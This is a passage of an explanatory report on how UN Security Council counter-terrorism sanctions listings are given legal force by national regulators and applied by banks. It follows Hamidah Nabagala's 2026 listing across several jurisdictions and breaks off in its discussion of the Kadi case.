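# Implementing UN Security Council Sanctions Lists through National Regulators and Private Banks

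## How a UN sanctions listing becomes a duty on a bank

A United Nations sanctions list names people and organisations whose money every member state must freeze. The Security Council, the fifteen-member UN body responsible for international peace and security, keeps several such lists, each tied to one conflict or threat. One of them covers Al-Qaida, the Islamic State (ISIL or Da'esh in UN usage) and their associates. A committee of the Council decides who goes on this list. Diplomats call it the 1267 Committee, after the resolution that created it in 1999. The Committee cannot freeze money itself. National law requires commercial banks to do this, and they use software that compares customers and payments with files of names.

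A listing (or designation) begins when a state proposes a name to the Committee and argues for its inclusion. If the Committee agrees, the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, publishes the entry and notifies governments. National law gives the entry force inside each country, a step known as transposition, and a regulator tells the firms it supervises. Banks then load the name, check their customers for it, and block and report any matches. A delay at any step leaves a listed person free to move money, and an error can lock someone else out of their account.

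### The Charter binds states

A listing gets its legal force from the UN Charter. Article 41, in the chapter on threats to the peace (Chapter VII), lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, including a full or partial break in economic relations. Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. A government therefore cannot refuse to enforce a listing on the ground that an investment treaty protects the listed person's property.

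UN sanctions listings impose duties on states, which are parties to the UN Charter, but not directly on banks. In most legal systems, a bank that withheld a customer's deposit on the basis of a UN announcement alone would be breaching its contract. It needs a domestic rule that requires it to withhold the money and protects it from the customer's claim. Some states have a standing law that automatically covers each new name on the UN list, while others issue a new legal instrument each time, so the transposition lag (the time between the UN decision and its legal effect in a country) varies a good deal.

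The list began with resolution 1267 of 15 October 1999, which froze the funds of the Taliban. The Taliban then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. A resolution the following year added bin Laden and his associates. After the Taliban fell, resolution 1390 of January 2002 dropped the link to Afghan territory, so the Committee could list people living anywhere, without targeting a state. The Council split the list in June 2011, when resolution 1988 moved the Taliban names to a separate committee and resolution 1989 left Al-Qaida with the old one. Resolution 2253 added ISIL to the list's title in December 2015, although the group had long been listed as "Al-Qaida in Iraq", and new entries still refer to it by that older listing.

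The current basis for the sanctions is resolution 2734, which the Council adopted on 10 June 2024 by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council kept the existing asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo (UN Security Council, *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime*, 2024). It also extended for 36 months the mandates of the Monitoring Team, the experts who advise the Committee, and of the Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from the list. Russia objected to a new passage on sexual violence as a tactic of terrorism, which it thought would dilute the list's purpose, but no one in the debate criticised the asset freeze.

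Resolution 1373, which the Council passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is often confused with the 1267 system. It obliges every state to freeze terrorist assets but, unlike the 1267 system, has no UN list of names. Each state draws up its own list, on its own initiative or at another state's request, and a listing in one state has no automatic effect in another. The usual test is reasonable grounds to suspect that the person meets the criteria. These national names do not appear on any UN list, which is one reason a person's assets may be frozen in London but not in Nairobi without either government breaching its obligations. Sanctions that states impose without a UN mandate, called autonomous sanctions, add to these differences between countries.

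### How a name gets onto the list

Any member state may propose a name. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the state should first approach, as far as possible, the person's country of residence or nationality for more information. It then submits a standard form with as much identifying detail as possible, including passport numbers and photographs. It also submits a statement of case, which sets out how the person meets the test of being "associated with" ISIL or Al-Qaida, any links to names already on the list, and the type of supporting evidence, such as intelligence, court records or open sources. The state may mark parts of the statement confidential and may ask the Committee not to reveal who made the proposal. The person need not have been charged or convicted, because the guidelines treat the sanctions as preventive.

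All fifteen Council members sit on the Committee, which normally meets in private and decides by consensus. It makes most decisions in writing. The Chair circulates the proposal, and members have ten full working days to object, though the Chair can shorten this period in an emergency. If nobody objects, the name goes on the list. A member that wants more time can place a hold, giving its reasons, and must report on its progress after three months. Unless a resolution sets another limit, a hold can last six months beyond the original period, with up to three more in extraordinary circumstances. If no member has objected by then, the name goes on the list. A hold also lapses when the member that placed it leaves the Council.

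The rules thus favour a proposal that members only doubt, while a single firm objection stops it. Any of the Committee's fifteen members can block a name, but a state that fails there can still take the matter to the full Council, where only the five permanent members have a veto.

### What the Secretariat sends out

Once the Committee has decided, the Secretariat has until the end of the next working day under the guidelines to publish the updated list online with a summary of the reasons for the listing. It issues a press release and sends every mission in New York a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter. In its note of 18 August 2026, for example, the Committee informed the permanent representatives of the entries it had amended (UN Security Council, 2026). Within three working days the Secretariat also writes to the country where the listed person is thought to be and to the country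 of nationality, reminding them to inform the person, and asks INTERPOL to issue a special notice.

This part of the guidelines deals with banks only indirectly. It encourages states to pass the list on to their financial institutions, border posts, charities and informal money-transfer businesses. However, anyone can get the list without going through diplomatic channels by subscribing to the Secretariat's e-mails or downloading the data directly.

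The UN Consolidated List is a single file that combines the lists of all the sanctions committees. The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2025) explains that the lists are combined to make implementation easier. The names fall under different regimes, with different criteria and sometimes different measures. The Secretariat publishes the file as a PDF and a web page for human readers and in XML, which labels each piece of information so that a program can tell a surname from a birthplace. OpenSanctions, a supplier of sanctions data, was reading the XML file every four hours in 2025 and issuing its own updated version once a day. A bank that buys its data from a supplier receives the UN's changes only after the supplier has issued its own update.

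The e-mails can arrive days after the file has changed. *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026), on the website Mr. Sanctions, reproduces an e-mail sent at 5:47 p.m. on Monday 23 November 2026 about a change the Secretariat had made the previous Friday. The delay did no harm in that case, because the 81 amendments only recorded that a periodic review of the entries had ended on 2 November. But a compliance officer who waited for the e-mail would have been three days behind the list, and would have been just as far behind if the change had added a new name.

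On 11 March 2025, the Secretariat counted 877 names on the Consolidated List, made up of 684 individuals and 193 entities. By 30 November 2026 the total had risen to 1,007, according to Sanctions Checklist's *Data Sources* (2026). Roughly a third of the names are on the 1267 Committee's list, which had 248 individuals and 88 entities on 4 June 2026, according to Sanctions Intel's *UN ISIL (Da'esh) & Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1267)* (2026). Both 2026 figures come from private aggregators of official lists, and the names change from month to month.

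These numbers are small compared with those for the other lists a large bank has to check. On the same November day, Sanctions Checklist counted 6,303 entries on the EU's financial sanctions list, 6,458 on the British list and 19,629 on the SDN List, the main blocking list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The EU and British totals include names adopted from the UN, but most of the entries a bank's software searches for never came before a UN committee.

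### Reading an entry

A sanctions entry must let a bank clerk in any country decide whether a customer is the person the Committee meant. The table below breaks down the entry for Ibrahim al-Asiri, a Saudi bomb maker for Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen, as it appeared in the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026).

| Field | What it holds | Al-Asiri's entry |
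|---|---|---|
| Permanent reference number | The regime ("QD" for the 1267 list), then "i" for an individual or "e" for an entity | QDi.291 |
| Name 1 to 4 | Four slots, to fit different naming customs | Ibrahim / Hassan / Tali / al-Asiri |
| Name (original script) | The name as its bearer would write it | The full name in Arabic |
| Date of birth | Known dates, with alternatives | 19 April 1982; 18 April 1982; 24/06/1402 in the Hijri calendar |
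| Good quality a.k.a. | Aliases sufficient for a positive identification | Nine, among them "Ibrahim Hasan Talea Aseeri" |
| Low quality a.k.a. | Aliases probably insufficient on their own | Abu Saleh; Abosslah; Abu-Salaah |
| Passport number | Travel documents, current or expired | Saudi Arabia F654645, expired 7 March 2010 |
| National identification number | Identity cards, tax numbers and the like | Saudi Arabia 1028745097 |
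| Listed on | Date of listing and of every amendment | 24 March 2011, amended seven times |
| Other information | Anything else that helps to identify the person | Role in the group; "Reportedly deceased in 2017" |

The nine good aliases are all spellings of one name. Arabic has no single agreed transcription into Latin letters, so "Asiri", "Assiri" and "Aseeri" may be the same man on three different passports. The two Western birth dates look like conversions of the same Hijri date. The low-quality aliases include "Abu Saleh", which means "father of Saleh". Many men are addressed this way, so a bank that stopped every payment to an Abu Saleh would stop payments to many men who are not on the list. A separate field for these aliases lets a bank give them less weight or use them only to confirm a match made on other grounds.

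Al-Asiri was still on the list nine years after his reported death. Before removing a dead person's name, the Committee wants official confirmation of the death and information on who would receive the frozen money.

His entry is detailed, but others give a bank much less to go on. When the Committee listed Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata al-Jaburi, an overseer of ISIL's finances, the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) gave no passport under his own name, but gave a Syrian identity card under an alias, Mustafa Adnan al-Aziz. The Committee listed a second financier, Abd el Hamid Salim Ibrahim Brukan al-Khatouni, on the same day, with one alias, a birth date, "Iraq" as birthplace and address, and no document number. A bank with an Iraqi customer of similar name and age would have to use the mother's name to determine whether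 he is the listed man. The entry includes her name, but few banks record this detail for their customers.

Press releases about amendments strike through deleted words and underline new ones. If someone copies the text without this formatting, the old and new words run together. The August 2026 notice then appears to name the Yemeni branch's leader as "Sa'ad bin Atef al-Awlaki Qasim Mohamed Mahdi Al-Rimi", which combines the names of the present leader and a former one. The XML file avoids the problem because it holds only the current entry.

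### What national law must make the bank do

The Security Council requires states to freeze assets but lets each state decide how to do so domestically. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, fills in much of the detail. According to the Council of Europe's *Targeted Financial sanctions*, the FATF made the UN freezes a required part of its standards in 2012, through two recommendations. The recommendations are not treaty law, but the FATF and its regional sister bodies assess how well countries meet them, and a poor assessment can put a country on the public "grey list".

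Recommendation 6 deals with terrorism and covers both names listed by the UN and names that states designate themselves under resolution 1373. Its interpretive note calls on countries to require everyone within their borders to freeze a listed person's funds "without delay and without prior notice". This is the 2012 wording, as reproduced in *Recommendation 6* by CFATF, the Caribbean branch of the FATF network. The note rules out prior notice because a customer with a day's warning could empty the account.

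Under the freeze, the bank must stop the listed person from moving or using assets it already holds, and nobody may make further funds, economic resources or financial services available to that person. The ban therefore covers incoming salary payments and new loans as well as withdrawals. The listed person still owns the frozen assets. Confiscation is a separate matter for the criminal courts, and the freeze does not depend on any prosecution.

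The duty covers accounts in the listed person's name, as well as assets held jointly, assets the person controls through others, income from those assets, and the funds of people acting on the person's behalf. A company with a listed owner may therefore be subject to the freeze even if the company itself is not on the list. To identify such companies, a bank has to know who owns or controls its corporate customers, information the UN file does not provide.

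The bank must report to the authorities any assets it freezes and any attempted transactions it refuses. The authorities must give the bank clear guidance and promptly tell it about each listing and delisting. They must also have a published procedure for releasing the funds of people who only share a listed person's name ("false positives") and a way to give listed people access to funds for basic expenses such as food and rent. Humanitarian aid has a separate exception, which the UN Security Council (2024) kept in place for this list through resolution 2761.

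CFATF's *Recommendation 7* sets nearly the same duties as Recommendation 6 toward people and companies that the UN has listed over the spread of weapons of mass destruction, chiefly in connection with North Korea and Iran, though states need not propose names. Unlike the note to Recommendation 6, its note expressly calls on countries to monitor whether banks comply and to back the duty with civil, administrative or criminal penalties.

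Both recommendations require action "without delay", which the FATF's glossary defines as ideally within hours of a designation by the Security Council or the committee concerned. For names that states choose under resolution 1373, the period starts when there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person. The purpose the glossary gives in both cases is to stop the money from disappearing before it can be frozen.

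The FATF counts from the Committee's decision, but the Secretariat has until the end of the following working day to publish it, so the matter of hours the standard allows can pass before a state has a name to act on. To meet the standard, a government has to watch the list itself and needs a law that gives effect to new listings without a minister's signature.

Al-Jaburi's case shows how quickly the official steps can happen. The Committee listed him on 26 March 2026. On 27 March the British foreign ministry (FCDO) added him to the UK Sanctions List under a British reference number, and its *Sanctions Notice* (2026) named the 2019 regulations that impose the freeze in the United Kingdom. Smaller jurisdictions can keep a similar pace. On 4 March 2022 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas wrote to its licensees about names that the Committee had removed the day before. Its notice, *International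 Obligations (Economic and Ancillary Measures) Act, Chapter 16 (IOEAMA)* (2022), cited the section of Bahamian law it was writing under. The BVI Financial Services Commission, the regulator in the British Virgin Islands, passes on the Secretariat's e-mail almost word for word.

The dates on such notices show when an authority issued them, but not when each bank loaded the new entry, whether it checked existing customers as well as new payments, or how long staff took to look at the alert.

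## One listing followed from New York to the banks: Hamidah Nabagala, 2024 to 2026

Hamidah Nabagala is a Ugandan woman who, according to the US Treasury and the 1267 Committee, acts as an intermediary for ISIL's money in central Africa. The United States blocked her property in July 2024, and six Gulf states joined it a year later. The Committee listed her on 30 March 2026, and the EU followed on 8 April. In July 2026 the Committee replaced her birth date and identity document and respelled her name, so the authorities that had copied the first entry had to copy the revised one. Her case is easy to trace through other governments' notices because hers was the only name in the Committee's 30 March announcement.

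### The American listing of 2024

OFAC put Nabagala on the SDN List on 23 July 2024, along with two men, Zayd Gangat and Abubakar Swalleh. Three days later, OFAC (2024) stated in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that it had determined she gave ISIL material or financial support. Such a determination is enough to block a person's property under Executive Order 13224, which President George W. Bush issued twelve days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The order requires neither a UN listing nor a criminal charge.

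The US Treasury's *Terrorist Financing Targeting Center Designates ISIS Facilitators in Africa* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the allegations. It places Nabagala in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reports an accusation that she funded an October 2021 bombing in Kampala, Uganda's capital, that killed one person and injured at least three. Ugandan authorities arrested an ISIL operative who had received money from her. The Treasury also alleges that she tried to smuggle her three children out of Uganda to ISIL camps in the Congo.

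That release announced a joint listing on 14 July 2025 by the Terrorist Financing Targeting Center, through which the US and Gulf governments coordinate such decisions. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, lists the center's members as Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The UN had still not listed Nabagala.

OFAC's entry for Nabagala carries a warning of "secondary sanctions risk". A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for someone marked this way can lose the accounts at American banks that it needs for most dollar payments. Many banks outside the United States therefore had a commercial reason to refuse her business from July 2024, even where their own law did not require them to.

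The UN may list people at different times even when OFAC listed them together. The UN Security Council announced Swalleh's listing on 16 June 2025, almost eleven months after OFAC's, while Nabagala's took twenty months. The public record gives no reason for the difference. A government may have proposed her name later, or a Committee member may have placed a hold on it, but the Committee's announcements do not report proposals or holds.

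When the UN Security Council announced her listing, under the number QDi.439, it gave the same birth date and Ugandan passport that OFAC had published in 2024. The UN entry probably drew on the American file, or both drew on the same third source. The Treasury had written that she was accused of funding the bombing, but according to the UN entry she "has been charged" with it.

### Nine days of notices

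In a note verbale sent to missions on 30 March, the UN Security Council (2026) encouraged states to act on e-mails, electronic copies or postings on the Committee's website. *Updates for Implementation of Section 51A of UAPA, 1967* (2026), from India's securities regulator, SEBI, has the earliest date of the notices that followed, also 30 March. India is nine and a half hours ahead of New York in late March, so SEBI may have used the date of the UN announcement instead of the date it issued the notice. The FCDO added Nabagala to the UK Sanctions List on 31 March, and CIMA (2026), the financial regulator of the Cayman Islands, passed on the British notice the same day. Pakistan's government also made a legal order on 31 March, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Entities and Individuals Associated with ISIL (Daeash) and Al-Qaeda* (2026) sets out in full.

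Two more island regulators wrote to their firms on 2 April: the Turks and Caicos Islands Financial Services Commission in *Financial Sanction Notice 24 of 2026* (2026) and the Central Bank of The Bahamas in *Public Notice* (2026). The EU acted last, through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/830* (2026).

| Date | Authority | What it did | Time from the UN listing |
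|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | OFAC | Blocked her property under US law | 20 months before |
| 14 July 2025 | US Treasury and six Gulf states | Announced a joint listing | 8 months before |
| 30 March 2026 | UN Security Council (1267 Committee) | Listed her as QDi.439 | – |
| 30 March 2026 | SEBI, India | Published a notice to securities firms | Same date |
| 31 March 2026 | FCDO, United Kingdom | Updated the UK Sanctions List | 1 day |
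| 31 March 2026 | CIMA, Cayman Islands | Passed on the British notice | 1 day |
| 31 March 2026 | Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Made a new legal order | 1 day |
| 2 April 2026 | Turks and Caicos Islands Financial Services Commission | Passed on the British update | 3 days |
| 2 April 2026 | Central Bank of The Bahamas | Notified the firms it supervises | 3 days |
| 8 April 2026 | European Commission | Published a regulation dated 7 April, in force the same day | 9 days |

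Some of these dates mark a change in the law, while others mark only a letter to firms about a change that had already happened, depending on how each country gives a UN listing legal force.

### Automatic effect in the United Kingdom

A UN listing takes effect in British law without any decision in London. Regulation 5 of *The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida (United Nations Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) makes anyone "for the time being named" on the 1267 Committee's list a designated person, so the Committee can add or remove a name without any change to the British text. Regulations 8 to 12 impose the asset freeze on every designated person. Ministers had little choice about this design, because section 13 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 requires regulations that carry out a UN freeze to cover the people the UN has named.

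On this reading, the British freeze on Nabagala began on 30 March, when the Committee made its decision, but the FCDO gives the "date designated" as 31 March, the day it updated its own list. The difference matters little for prosecutions, because a bank commits the offence only if it knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, that it is dealing with a designated person's funds. A bank that let a payment through on the evening of 30 March, before the British notice came out, would have a plausible defence.

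A 2020 order extends the same regulations, with modifications, to the British overseas territories. The freeze therefore probably already applied in the Turks and Caicos for three days before firms there were notified on 2 April. New UN listings also take effect automatically in Canada and Switzerland.

The government gains this speed by giving up the chance to examine an entry before it binds a bank. British officials cannot hold back a name even if the birth date looks doubtful or the allegations seem weak. To exclude someone, ministers would have to change the regulations and breach the country's obligations under the Charter. The birth date in Nabagala's first entry, which the Committee withdrew in July, was added to her British listing one day after the UN published it.

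### A new legal act for each name

Pakistan makes a new order every time the Committee changes the list, and by the end of March 2026 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 429 of them. Order 542(I)/26 cites the relevant Security Council resolutions and invokes a power that the government has held since the United Nations (Security Council) Act of 1948. It subjects one person, Hamidah Nabagala, to the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo, and reproduces the UN press release as an annex. A director general at the ministry signed the order the day after the Committee's decision. In one circulating copy, question marks have replaced the Arabic spelling of her name, leaving only the spelling in Latin letters.

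Hong Kong also publishes a new notice for each change. When the Committee for the Taliban list amended 17 entries on 28 April 2026, New York time, the government published its gazette notice on 29 April, according to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *UNSC ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions* (2026). For the Sudan list, the Chief Executive may use a gazette notice to specify the people the UN has named. The Hong Kong Security Bureau (2026) sent out an updated Sudan list, also on 29 April, and promised another message once the Gazette had published it, so firms had the names before the notice gave them legal force.

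A government can therefore write a new law for each name and still act within a day, provided that one office can prepare and sign it. Like the automatic method, though, a one-day order leaves little time to check the entry. The government still formally decides on each name, and could in principle refuse or wait. It also has to issue an order for every name, because if it missed one, that person's money would not be frozen.

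The EU's method resembles Pakistan's but has more steps. The basic law is Council Regulation (EC) No 881/2002 of 27 May 2002, which orders the freeze and lists the people it covers in Annex I. Article 7 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend that annex when the UN changes its list. Each amendment is a separate, numbered regulation, and Commission Regulation 2026/830, which added Nabagala, was the 356th. The 243rd was made in March 2016, so the Commission has since made about eleven a year. Each amendment applies directly in all 27 member states, so their parliaments or ministries don't have to act separately.

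Regulation 2026/830 is three pages long. According to its recitals, the Committee decided on 30 March to add one entry, and the annex "should therefore be amended accordingly". The new entry follows the UN text almost word for word, down to an alias, "Hamidah", that is identical to her first name. The extra days brought no visible improvement in the data. The main thing the EU gains from its slower method is a right of review. The regulation is an EU legal act, so Nabagala can challenge it before the EU's courts, which insist on reviewing such listings themselves even when the name comes from the UN.

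### A separate American decision

OFAC must make its own finding under American law before it puts anyone on the SDN List, so a UN listing is not enough by itself. OFAC can act before the UN does, after it, or without any UN listing. It did not need the agreement of fifteen Council members to act against Nabagala, and it blocked her property 615 days before the Committee listed her.

The US government keeps full control over its list in this way and can leave out a name the UN has adopted. But an OFAC listing directly binds only people and property under US jurisdiction, though secondary sanctions put some pressure on foreign banks. Between July 2024 and March 2026, a bank with no dollar business in a country outside the Gulf group had no duty to freeze Nabagala's money unless its own government had listed her. A person also cannot appeal a US listing to the UN Ombudsperson, who can help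 only with the UN list.

### How long the EU takes

Nine days is a long time under the FATF standard, which calls for action ideally within hours. Part of the delay was due to Easter, which fell on 5 April in 2026. The period included Good Friday, a weekend and Easter Monday, leaving at most five working days.

The previous amendment took less time. The Committee listed two ISIL financiers, al-Jaburi and al-Khatouni, on 26 March, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/819* (2026) brought them under the EU freeze on 1 April, six days (four working days) later. Both regulations took effect on the day they were published, so the time was spent preparing the text. Two cases from one spring are too few for an average, but in both the EU took several days to do what Pakistan and Hong Kong did in one.

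Evaluators have criticised this lag for years. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's committee for assessing measures against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviewed its reports on 13 EU member states. The reports found that the EU does not put the UN's Al-Qaida and Taliban listings into effect without delay, because the Commission's departments have to consult one another and translators have to put the new entries into all the EU's official languages (MONEYVAL, 2024). The evaluators acknowledged that the Commission had introduced a faster procedure, but found that some delay remained.

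Some of the reports add that the delay can amount to prior notice, which the FATF standard forbids. Nabagala's name was on the UN's website for nine days before Regulation 2026/830 appeared. She can hardly have needed the warning, since the United States had listed her long before, but someone whom the UN lists first would have time to move assets before they were frozen.

The same fault affects the UN lists on weapons of mass destruction. MONEYVAL again reports a delay between the UN's decision and the EU's for North Korea and Iran. Its evaluators accepted that the delay had less practical effect in some cases. Poland's report noted that the EU had already listed the Iranian people and companies by the time the UN named them, and that it also required prior authorisation for transactions with them. These safeguards do not cover a name that the EU had not listed before the UN did.

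The EU also keeps its own terrorist list under resolution 1373. Some of the MONEYVAL reports found no delay with that list, because the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, makes the decision itself and the freeze applies at once. The delay arises when the EU has to turn another body's decision into its own law.

The EU is not the only jurisdiction that is late. In an article for sanctions professionals, Rietbroek reports an FATF finding that only 34 percent of 59 sampled jurisdictions, or about 20, put UN designations on the lists against weapons proliferation into effect without delay. The quick responses to Nabagala's listing in London, Islamabad and George Town may give too favourable a picture of the world as a whole, because countries that publish dated notices are also more likely to act promptly.

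### What banks in the EU do before the regulation appears

Member states can try to fill the gap with national measures, most directly a stopgap law that makes the UN list binding inside the country until the EU regulation arrives. When MONEYVAL assesses an EU member, its evaluators consider how far national arrangements make up for the Commission's delay, so governments can improve their ratings without any change at EU level. Romania has recently improved on both of the FATF's recommendations on targeted sanctions, although some shortcomings remain, according to the Council of Europe's *Romania makes progress in technical compliance on targeted financial sanctions*. But national stopgaps differ, so a listed person's account may be frozen in one member state and open in another for a few days.

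Some countries have relied on softer methods. Hungary's missions to the UN and the EU watch for changes to the lists and alert the ministries at home. Lithuanian authorities told evaluators in 2018 that banks and other service providers applied new UN listings on weapons proliferation immediately, before the EU had acted, and most of the firms the evaluators met confirmed this.

A bank takes a legal risk if it freezes a person's funds before the Commission has added the name to the annex of Regulation 881/2002, without a national law to support the freeze. Article 6 protects a bank from liability if it freezes funds in good faith on the basis that the Regulation requires it. The Regulation does not require a freeze until the name is in the annex, so the protection may not apply. The bank may prefer to delay a payment while it asks questions, or to hope that the customer does not move the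 money.

Article 27 of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (Regulation 2024/1624) will regulate this interval across the Union for the first time, but will not eliminate it. From the moment the UN makes a listing public until the EU freeze applies, a bank will have to record the assets it manages for listed customers, the transactions they attempt and the transactions it carries out for them. The duty extends to companies that a UN-listed person controls or in which listed persons hold more than half of the ownership rights. It covers the Al-Qaida list and the lists on weapons proliferation. The rules will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

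Article 27 requires banks to keep records but does not order a freeze, so a customer could still empty an account on the third day, though investigators would have a trail to follow. Article 26 will require banks to check their customers again after any new designation under "targeted financial sanctions", which the Regulation defines by reference to EU measures. The explicit duty to re-check therefore begins only when the EU acts, but a bank must already have found the UN-listed customer to keep the records Article 27 requires.

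### From the Official Journal to the data file

Publication in the EU's Official Journal makes the freeze binding, but banks screen against a structured data file. The Commission's financial services department produces one, the Financial Sanctions Database. According to OpenSanctions' *EU sanctions data*, the file usually lags the Journal by a day or two, but the delay can reach a week after a large package of sanctions and once reached three weeks over the Christmas holidays. OpenSanctions follows the Journal for its own product, so it has good reason to watch closely, but it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

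At the usual pace, Nabagala's entry would have reached the EU file on 9 or 10 April, ten or eleven days after the UN listing. It may have appeared sooner, since according to MONEYVAL the database also includes UN listings that the EU has not yet adopted, marked as pending. A bank that loads the pending entries can check its customers against them early, but it has no basis in EU law for a freeze until the EU adopts the listing.

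OpenSanctions blames the delay on a probable shortage of staff and on poor coordination between the Council, which imposes most EU sanctions, and the Commission, which publishes the data. When OpenSanctions requested documents about the delay, the Commission said it had only a software manual, which it withheld for security reasons. Poor coordination is a less convincing explanation for the Al-Qaida list, because the director-general who signs the amendments to Regulation 881/2002 heads the same department that maintains the file. The department therefore knows about each amendment before it appears in the Journal.

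The delay is harder to excuse now that EU Regulation 2024/886, on instant payments, requires payment firms to check their clients "immediately" when EU sanctions change. To do that in the first day or two, a firm has to read the Journal itself or pay a supplier to turn the legal text into data.

### Four versions of her name

In spring 2026 the lists all recorded her name as Hamidah Nabagala, but they differed on its other spellings and on how much weight a bank should give them.

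| List | Other spellings | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC, July 2024 | Hamida Nabaggala; Hamidah Nabaggala | Apparently strong |
| UN Security Council, March 2026 | Nabaggala; Nabaggaka; Hamida; Hamidah | Low quality |
| FCDO, March 2026 | Hamidah Nabaggaka; Hamida Nabaggala | Low quality |
| European Commission, April 2026 | Nabaggala; Nabaggaka; Hamida; Hamidah | Low quality |

OFAC's notice prints both variants as ordinary aliases. Sanctions Checklist's *Nabagala Hamidah*, a private copy of the SDN entry, marks each of them "strong". The UN gave the variants a low grade because it split them into single words, and "Hamida" alone would match a great many women. The British foreign ministry joined the words into two full names but kept the UN's low grade. "Hamida Nabaggala" is therefore a strong alias under the US listing and a weak one under the British listing, which matters where screening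 software gives weak aliases less weight.

On 8 July 2026 the Committee corrected the entry. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026) adds a second "g" to her surname, changes her birth date from 9 March 1996 to 23 February 1989, and replaces her passport with a Ugandan national identity number. The card for that number had expired in March 2025, a year before the listing. Her number begins with "CF89", while OFAC's notice gives Swalleh, a man born in 1992, a number that begins with "CM92". The first characters therefore seem to record the holder's sex and year of birth, in which case her new number would match her new birth date.

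The Committee gave no reason for the changes. The passport and the earlier birth date may belong to a different woman with a similar name. If so, she would have matched the UN's entry on every detail a bank normally checks for exactly 100 days, while the woman the Committee meant to list might have passed the same check with her real birth date. Nabagala may also have held the passport under a false date of birth, in which case banks have lost a useful way to recognise her.

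The FCDO made the correction on 10 July, two days after the UN, and the Cayman Islands passed it on the same day. The EU took thirteen days. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1812* (2026) is dated 16 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 20 July and took effect the next day. Easter does not explain this delay. The July regulation lacks the April regulation's recital on the need for immediate effect, so the Commission seems to have treated the correction as less urgent than the listing, although it was just as urgent for a woman who shared the old details. For the eleven days between the UK and EU corrections, a bank with offices in London and Paris had two official birth dates for the same person.

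After the correction, the lists also no longer used the same main name for her. The EU now lists her as Hamida Nabaggala. The British notice changed the birth date and the documents but kept "Hamidah Nabagala" as the primary name, with the EU's version as a low-quality alias. The UN and EU lists now give "Nabaggala" as both her surname and a low-quality alias, because nobody removed the alias when it became the main spelling.

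CIMA's *Financial Sanctions* (2026) gives Cayman Islands firms the corrected British entry with the new birth date but omits the identity number, the only document number still listed for her, so a firm there has to open the British list to find it. OFAC's 2024 notice has the passport and the 1996 birth date. Unless OFAC makes the same correction, a bank that screens against both the American and the UN lists has to search for her under those details as well as the UN's, which are a 1989 birth date and an expired identity card.

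## The Kadi case: why courts review names copied from the UN list

The EU is slow to copy a UN listing, but the listed person can challenge the EU's copy in court. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, established that right in a dispute that lasted from 2001 to 2013. He won twice at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but his money in Europe stayed frozen until the 1267 Committee removed his name. His case changed how the EU handles UN names and helped push the Security Council to create its own remedy.

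### Two days to copy a name, four years to a first ruling

The Committee published Kadi's name on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. According to the European Court of Justice's *Kadi v Council & Commission* (2008), the European Commission added him to the EU list on 19 October, a week faster than it added Nabagala in 2026. The entry gave his name, two other spellings and "Jeddah, Saudi Arabia", but no birth date or passport number. On 9 November the Committee listed the Barakaat International Foundation, based in a Stockholm suburb, and the Commission copied that entry three days later. Nobody told Kadi or the foundation what the evidence against them was.

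Each of them asked the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, to annul the listing. They argued that the EU had frozen their property without hearing them or giving them an effective way to contest the freeze. The court dismissed both actions on 21 September 2005. It reasoned that the EU regulation only carried out a Security Council resolution that left the EU no discretion, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the resolution, which EU judges had no power to do. The court allowed one exception, for breaches of jus cogens, the few rules of international law so basic that no state may depart from them, but it found no such breach.

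Kadi and the foundation appealed. France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported the result but thought even the exception went too far. They argued that neither the right to a fair hearing nor the right to property can be a rule that allows no departure, because both have accepted limits.

### How the Court of Justice reasoned in 2008

On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice set the 2005 rulings aside, basing its reasoning on the EU's own law (European Court of Justice, 2008). It described the founding treaty as a "basic constitutional charter", under which neither member states nor EU institutions can avoid review of whether their acts are lawful. An EU act is lawful only if it respects fundamental rights, and no international agreement can alter that condition. The condition therefore applies to every EU regulation, wherever its contents come from.

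The Court then accepted that it could not review a Security Council resolution, even for compliance with jus cogens, a power the lower court had claimed. But Regulation 881/2002 was an EU act, which it could review, and annulling it would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. The Court added that the UN Charter lets each member choose how to give effect to resolutions at home, so it does not rule out judicial review of the domestic act.

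Some governments had cited the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which had declined to review the actions of international forces and administrators in Kosovo under a UN mandate. The EU court in Luxembourg answered that those actions were the UN's own and took place outside the territory of the states being sued. The EU, by contrast, had adopted Regulation 881/2002 itself.

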